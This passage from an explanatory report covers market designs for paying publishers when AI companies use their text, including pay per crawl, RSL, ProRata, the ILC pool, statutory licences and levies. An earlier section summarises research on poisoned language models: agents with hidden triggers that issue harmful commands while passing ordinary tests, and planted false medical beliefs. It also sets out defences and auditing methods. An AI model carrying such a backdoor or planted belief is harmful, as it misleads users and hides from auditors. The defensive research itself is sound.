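Delaying the use of the text makes more sense. Carlini and colleagues proposed this for datasets that copy Wikipedia at regular intervals. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then preserves it. A marketplace could hold text from new sellers for several months, long enough for a stolen identity or a suspicious group of accounts to be discovered. This works much better for text that stays useful, such as a guide to roses, than for text that is needed quickly, such as election results.

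### Auditing the trained model

Ordinary tests reveal very little about a hidden trigger. At 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5 percent on a set of general ability tests, and the clean model scored 58.3 percent. The finished agents almost never issued the harmful command on ordinary requests without the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to come across it by chance or find signs of it inside the model.

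Auditors have a better chance of finding a planted belief, because it affects answers to ordinary questions, but they still have to ask about the right subject. Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, but checking the models' answers against a database of medical knowledge caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. That check requires a reliable database, and while one exists for drug interactions, there is none for how comfortable different cars are.

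Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's actions before the computer carries it out, for example by limiting what the agent may do or asking a person to approve risky commands. This can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows what triggered it, but it doesn't prevent a model from giving biased advice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless triggers in their own training data at different doses and see which survive. This would provide evidence from full-sized commercial models, which outside researchers can't afford to train. A marketplace could similarly test its screening by submitting harmless marked documents through ordinary seller accounts and counting how many its reviewers accept. The measured acceptance rate could then replace the 50 percent assumed here.

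## Which market designs have been proposed, and which would reward good writing?

Most of the money AI companies have paid for text has gone through private contracts with large publishers. Websites can now also charge crawlers for each page, offer their articles in a marketplace, or join a pool that licenses thousands of publishers together. Some lawmakers and economists want the law to set a price instead. Most of these designs base payment on use, because use is easier to measure than quality.

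### Charging crawlers for each page

In mid-2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and launched a marketplace called pay per crawl, according to Brookings. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price and the web's standard "payment required" code, 402. The crawler receives the page only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. At launch, a site had to charge the same price for every page.

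Most crawlers seem to leave when asked to pay. In an announcement by the RSL Collective (2025), a nonprofit that licenses text on behalf of publishers, a Cloudflare vice president said there were over a billion of these payment requests a day. If crawlers paid one cent each time, publishers would collect $3.65 billion a year, nearly fifteen times the total value of OpenAI's five-year contract with News Corp.

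Pay per crawl gives a writer a reason to produce more pages, because each one can be sold. But the AI company has to decide whether to pay before its crawler has read the page, so it can judge the page only by the site's reputation or its own past purchases there. With one price per site, a year-long investigation also costs the same as a list of recipes.

Anyone who writes for influence can give their work away. Accurate news outlets already restrict AI crawlers more often than inaccurate ones do. If accurate outlets charge and propagandists don't, an AI company trying to save money will train on more propaganda.

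Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a site state, in a form crawlers can read, what a buyer may do with its pages as well as the price. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* explains that RSL adds these terms to robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers instructions. A site can offer its pages for free, ask for credit, or charge by subscription, per crawl or per inference. With per-inference pricing, the AI company pays each time it uses a page to write an answer.

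The choice between the last two can greatly change what a site earns. Suppose a chatbot's operator fetches a page once, stores it and uses it in 10,000 answers. The site earns one cent if it charges one cent per crawl, but $10 if it charges a tenth of a cent per inference. However, only the operator knows how often it used the stored copy. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* argues that every scheme that sells access has a related problem, because once a page is on an AI company's servers, the publisher loses control of it and can't trace its use.

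Engadget calls enforcement "an open question", since a crawler can ignore robots.txt. Two developments have made RSL somewhat harder to ignore. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have signed up to use it when they check crawlers. The RSL Collective also offers a way to encrypt paywalled articles and books so that a crawler without a licence can't read them.

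Some publishers are also trying contract law. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that these publishers have added terms to their websites that allow crawling only for search, and that they plan to bill AI companies that crawl for other purposes and sue those that don't pay. A court would first have to accept that a crawler can agree to a contract by visiting a page.

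Publishers also have a reason to agree on one set of terms, because an AI company can more easily ignore a hundred different ones. SPUR, a coalition founded by British media companies including the BBC and *The Guardian*, is writing shared standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. It gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including *The New York Times*, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. SPUR doesn't sell licences, and its members make their own deals.

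### Marketplaces

A marketplace brings many publishers and buyers together under standard terms. TollBit, a start-up, detects AI crawlers for publishers and sells the crawlers access, charging per use. Brookings counts more than a dozen such intermediaries, up from a handful in 2024. Microsoft runs its own marketplace that pays publishers per use, and Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that AP has joined it. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* says Yahoo was one of the first partners.

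ProRata makes a search box that publishers put on their own sites, and it sells advertisements inside it. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, ProRata estimates what share of each answer came from each publisher and divides half of the revenue among them in those proportions. If an advertisement earns 4 cents and a newspaper supplied 60 percent of the answer, the newspaper gets 1.2 cents, even if the reader asked the question on a competitor's site.

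More than 200 companies with almost 1,500 publications have signed up with ProRata, and over 150 of those publications have installed the box. All the answers come from licensed text, so nobody can plant a page in them without a contract. The weakness is that ProRata has to attract readers who could ask ChatGPT instead.

Smaller publishers can join some marketplaces without hiring a negotiator. Digiday reports that members of the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, can sign a standard contract it has agreed with Bria, an AI company that splits revenue equally with publishers according to how much it uses their work. Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones, pays royalties when its corporate customers' AI systems draw on publishers' articles, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. These customers may be better buyers than the maker of a free chatbot,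 because a bank that relies on an article about a supplier has a reason to pay for an accurate one.

Google is testing the design that comes closest to paying for quality. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google pays a publisher when its work "significantly" contributes to an AI answer. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the scheme has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones.

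Google alone judges what counts as significant. A publisher sees a monthly sum, with some history, but not how Google calculated it. If the sum falls from $40 to $15, she can't tell whether her articles got worse, readers asked about other things, or Google changed the formula. Secrecy makes the formula harder to game, but it also leaves a publisher who wants to earn more without knowing what to write.

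Brookings sees a deeper problem, which it calls a double bind. AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites, so publishers need licensing income to replace the lost advertising, but the companies that took the visits increasingly run the licensing markets. Microsoft is one such company. Its own data show that its Copilot chatbot cut click-through rates to publishers by up to 94 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*. Independent start-ups offer only limited protection, because most depend on venture capital and a large technology company could buy them.

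One reply is that charging crawlers takes a large company. A start-up can't easily block them across millions of sites, whereas Cloudflare can because the sites' traffic already passes through it. Publishers can also sell through several channels at once, and anyone may use RSL. These are good answers for Cloudflare, which doesn't run a large chatbot that competes with publishers for readers, but weaker ones for Google. Brookings reports that publishers can't keep their pages out of Google's AI without becoming harder to find in its search results. A publisher that depends on Google for readers therefore has to accept whatever Google pays.

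### A pool for thousands of publishers

Separate contracts between 3,000 publishers and 20 AI companies would take 60,000 negotiations. If one body acted for all the publishers, 3,020 agreements would be enough. Musicians have used this arrangement for over a century. In the United States, for example, the society ASCAP collects fees from radio stations and bars and divides them among songwriters.

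The RSL Collective was set up to do the same for online text, and it changed its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) in November 2026. Its membership grew from about 1,500, when the Reuters Institute wrote about it, to more than 3,000 when it launched under the new name. Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, reports that its first customer is Yahoo Scout, an AI tool that answers questions. Publishers can join the ILC for free, leave when they like and still sign their own deals. The ILC will keep a percentage of the income to cover its costs.

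Yahoo pays one fee for access to all the members' work. The sum is secret, but Sara Guaglione of Digiday reports that it is based on a percentage of the customer's revenue, and that this percentage rises as revenue grows, so a start-up can afford to join. Using one more article doesn't raise the fee, so Yahoo has no reason to skip a small newspaper's page to save money, as a company that pays per crawl might.

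The ILC divides the money according to how Scout uses each page and whether it credits the publisher. In an example Nieman Lab quotes from Guaglione's article, a page that an AI product uses to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that the product displays and credits to AP. This rule favours work that supplies most of an answer. But it pays publishers least when they get nothing else, since readers who never see a publisher's name can't visit its site. If the aim were to make up for lost visits, uncredited use should earn more.

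Yahoo is a weak test of whether AI companies will pay. It was an early backer of RSL, and Veseling lists it among the publishers the collective represents, so the first buyer was already a member. Scout is also fairly new. It appeared in a test version in January and runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo's fee covers the pages Scout uses in answers, not the text Claude was trained on.

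Mather Economics, a firm that analyses data for publishers, estimated on the day of the launch that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue, or $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion of every $10 billion. This is an estimate of what text might be worth, and an AI company will agree to pay such a share only if refusing would cost it more.

Publishers that bargain as a group can stop an AI company from playing one off against another, but they can't force it to sign a deal. Almost the entire Danish news industry bargains through one organization, and no member had made its own deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute described it. Search engines signed interim agreements to show extracts from articles, but most large AI companies did not sign. In February 2026 the organization announced that it was suing OpenAI.

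Sag objects to collective licensing on other grounds. ASCAP can find out which songs a radio station played, but nobody can reliably trace a model's answer to the texts it was trained on. A collective for training text would therefore have no sound basis for dividing the money. Sag expects it to pay mostly the large copyright owners who already have deals, and compares the arrangement to a tax or to the medieval sale of indulgences, in which sinners paid the Church for forgiveness.

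The ILC's contract with Yahoo avoids this objection because it covers retrieval, where Scout's operator can record which pages Scout used. Sag is mostly right about training, since the attribution methods researchers have tested are still easy to fool. But a tax can be worth having if the money pays for something useful. That leaves the question of who should receive the money, which supporters of statutory licences and levies also have to answer.

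### Prices set by law

A statutory licence lets anyone use certain works without asking permission, as long as they pay a price set by law or a regulator. The European Parliament study that Brookings discusses recommends this as the main way to pay for training data, partly because selective deals leave gaps in the data. Christian Peukert, who led the research on Unsplash photographers, has also argued for one.

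In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting AI developers train on any work they had obtained lawfully, with no way for owners to opt out. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single collecting body, which would pass the money on. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

An advantage of a fee based on revenue over a fee for each work is that it would give an AI company no reason to leave out small newspapers. At a rate of 2 percent, a company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $200 million whether it trained on ten newspapers or ten thousand. In Yang and Zhang's model, by contrast, a fee for each work leads the company to train on less text.

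A statutory licence sets only what AI companies pay. Its effect on writing depends on how the collecting body divides the money, and paying by length or by the number of works would encourage people to write filler.

Many publishers would rather decide who may use their work and at what price. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) describes statutory licences as "generally disfavored". A legal guide, Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), warns that compulsory licences can hold back new technology and markets by imposing inflexible terms. It cites a voluntary alternative from the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body that since 2024 has sold companies the right to use millions of works in their internal AI systems. In Britain, a House of Lords committee has also called for stronger licensing, and for the government to rule out any exception that would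 let AI companies train on protected works without permission.

Supporters of set prices can reply that a right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that nobody wants to bargain with. Veseling reports that John Boyden, the RSL Collective's head of partnerships, described compensation for the vast majority of publishers as "effectively zero". A statutory licence would pay small newspapers without requiring them to negotiate.

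Brookings proposes a compromise in which a statutory licence covers every publisher except those that opt out to make their own deals. This respects consent, but it could weaken the scheme. Suppose a thousand articles from each of three newspapers are worth $100, $40 and $10 to AI companies. If the regulator sets the price at the average, $50, the first newspaper leaves to sell its work for more. The average for the other two is $25, and if the regulator lowers the price to that, the second newspaper leaves too. Paying by use would slow this down, because newspapers whose articles appear in more answers would earn more within the scheme.

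Nordic countries have long used another compromise, the extended collective licence. A body that represents most owners negotiates the price, rather than a regulator setting it. The law then extends the agreement to owners who are not members, who can usually opt out. But the Danish case shows that this works only if the AI companies agree to bargain.

A levy is simpler still. The government charges AI companies and spends the money on creators or culture, without pricing particular works. Many European countries raised money for musicians through a levy on blank cassettes. The law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun have proposed a levy on AI providers and an easy way for copyright owners to opt out.

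A levy could reach writers whose employers or publishers own their copyright. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that the European Union's approach to AI licensing may leave creators with little, because the money goes to whoever holds the rights. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports that she found weaknesses in both remedies she examined: a levy that supports culture in general, and a right to payment that an author keeps even after selling the copyright.

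### One investigation and a thousand machine-written pages

How a design divides money matters most when careful work competes with cheap work. Suppose a local newspaper spends $20,000 on a 4,000-word investigation that finds lead in the town's drinking water. Someone else spends about 80 cents to have a language model write 1,000 pages of 1,000 words each on household questions.

Over the next year, ten crawlers each fetch every page once, for training or to build a search index. Chatbots also fetch the investigation 5,000 times to answer users' questions, and they credit the newspaper each time. They fetch each machine-written page twice to check a fact, without crediting the page.

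The table compares three ways of paying for this. The rates are assumptions, except the last, which comes from the earlier example of a $1 billion fund for 15 trillion tokens.

| | Pay per crawl | Pool that pays by use and credit | Statutory licence that pays by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 cent per fetch | 3 cents per credited use, 1 cent per fact check | $67 per million tokens |
| Investigation | $50.10 | $150 | 36 cents |
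| 1,000 machine-written pages | $120 | $20 | $89 |

Only the pool pays more for the investigation than for the thousand machine-written pages, because it doesn't count training crawlers and gives extra weight to credited use. But the pages would earn more if chatbots credited each one in more than five answers, which could easily happen if they are about subjects that nobody else has covered.

The investigation loses money on AI income alone under all three designs. At the pool's rate, chatbots would have to credit it about 670,000 times to cover its cost. A smaller payment can still matter because the newspaper also earns money from readers. If readers bring in $19,900, an expected $150 from the pool is enough to cover the investigation's cost, but $50 from crawlers is not. The machine-written pages make a profit in every column, even without readers.

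The newspaper may not receive the full $150, because copyright protects its sentences but not the fact that the water contains lead. Any site can report the finding in its own words. If chatbots credit those other reports in half of their answers, the newspaper gets $75. Under pay per crawl, an AI company could pay the newspaper almost nothing by crawling the free versions instead.

Like any scheme that pays by use, the pool can also be exploited with fake questions. If a publisher's program asked Scout 100,000 questions that only her pages answer, the $3,000 she earned would come out of other publishers' shares, because Yahoo's fee depends on its revenue. The ILC therefore needs to see enough of Yahoo's records to detect fake questions, and to withhold the money when it finds them.

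### An intermediary that pays for originality

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain with the AI company for all creators together. This would save on negotiations and also prevent the company from using its market power against each creator separately. The intermediary would then divide the money according to what each creator's work adds for society, after accounting for its overlap with other people's work.

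The intermediary would use a two-part tariff, which is a rate per unit of effort plus a fixed sum. Suppose each unit of effort from the earlier writer, whose work overlaps with nobody's, is worth $1,000 to the company. One unit costs her $500, and her total cost rises with the square of her effort. If the company deals with her directly, it offers $500 a unit. She supplies half a unit, earns $250 and keeps $125 after costs, and the company keeps $250.

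The two sides together gain the most from a full unit of effort, but she will supply that much only at a rate of $1,000 a unit. At that rate, the company would pay as much as the work is worth and gain nothing. The intermediary solves this with the fixed sum. For example, it could pay her $1,000 a unit minus a fixed $300, and charge the company the same amount. She still earns $1,000 for each additional unit, so she supplies a full one. She keeps $200 after costs and the company keeps $300, so both are better off.

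Writers whose work overlaps get a lower rate. In the earlier example of two travel writers who relied on the same guidebook, one more unit of effort from either would add about a ninth as much as a unit from someone who had explored the city herself. If the original writer's rate were $1,000, theirs would be about $111. Each of the two supplied one unit, so together they would receive $222 for texts worth $667. The intermediary could bargain for part of the remaining $445 and pay it to creators as fixed subsidies.

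This removes the originality penalty, because each writer's rate equals the value of her extra effort. It would also suit the investigation. The machine-written pages would earn little if they repeated what models had already learned, however many there were.

Dai and colleagues get this result by assuming full information, meaning that the intermediary knows how original each writer is, how much effort she made and what it cost her. They call the proposal a first step rather than a definitive policy, and they leave out conflicts of interest between the intermediary and the creators. In practice, writers could exaggerate their originality, and fixed subsidies would attract people who use several names to collect more than one.

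The ILC already has part of what this intermediary needs, since it bargains for thousands of publishers and has its own rule for dividing the money. It could come closer to this design by paying more to the first page that reported a fact and less to later versions. Scout can compare the dates and wording of the pages it retrieves, though it would sometimes mistake a fast copy for the original.

### How the designs compare

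| Design | Pays for new work? | Rewards originality? | Resists false names? | Keeps out planted text? | Reaches small publishers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl (Cloudflare) | Yes, by the page | No, if a site has one price | Yes, but not extra pages | No, propagandists can charge nothing | Yes, if crawlers agree to pay |
| Machine-readable terms (RSL) | Only if the terms charge for it | Only if the site charges more for it | Depends on the payment terms | No | Anyone can post terms, but AI companies may ignore them |
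| Marketplaces (Microsoft, TollBit) | Yes, when buyers use it | Only if buyers look for it | Mostly, since payment follows use | Partly, if the operator checks sellers | Some |
| ProRata | Yes, when an answer uses it | Partly, through its share of the answer | Mostly, though copies can take a share | Better than most, since it uses only licensed text | Yes, but its audience is small |
| Google's pilot | Yes, if Google judges that it contributed | Possibly, but the formula is secret | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
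| Collective pool (ILC) | Yes, when an answer uses it | Partly, if the chatbot credits the original | Mostly, but not fake questions or copies | No, if the chatbot also searches the open web | Yes |
| Statutory licence | Depends on how the money is divided | Not if it pays by length | Yes if it pays by length, not if it pays by name | No | Yes |
| Levy spent on grants | Yes, if grants fund future work | Yes, if those who award them choose well | Fairly well, since applicants can be checked | No effect | Yes, if the rules reserve money for them |
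| Dai and colleagues' intermediary | Yes | Yes | Only by assumption | Outside the model | Yes, in theory |

Among the designs now in operation, those that pay when a page helps answer a question give the best incentives. A publisher cannot earn more by splitting her work among ten names, because the total number of uses stays the same. Filler that no chatbot retrieves earns nothing. The main weakness of these designs is that they pay for whatever the chatbot selects, which adds to the existing rewards for writing pages that chatbots tend to cite.

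None of these designs does much to keep out planted text. ProRata's closed collection helps, but a chatbot that searches the open web can still retrieve a propagandist's page, whether or not the propagandist joins a pool. Payment may make this worse if it leads AI companies to favour free pages. A blanket fee avoids that incentive because the company pays nothing extra to use a member's accurate article.

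Work that is expensive to produce and easy to summarize needs a different source of money. A levy of 1 percent on $10 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million, enough for 5,000 investigations like the one into the town's water. Canada's Local Journalism Initiative, which the government renewed in 2026, already uses public money to pay for reporters in places with little coverage. Such a grant pays for work in advance, so nobody has to measure what the finished article added to a model. But someone has to choose which newspapers get the money, and if the government chooses, it could favour those that don't criticize it.
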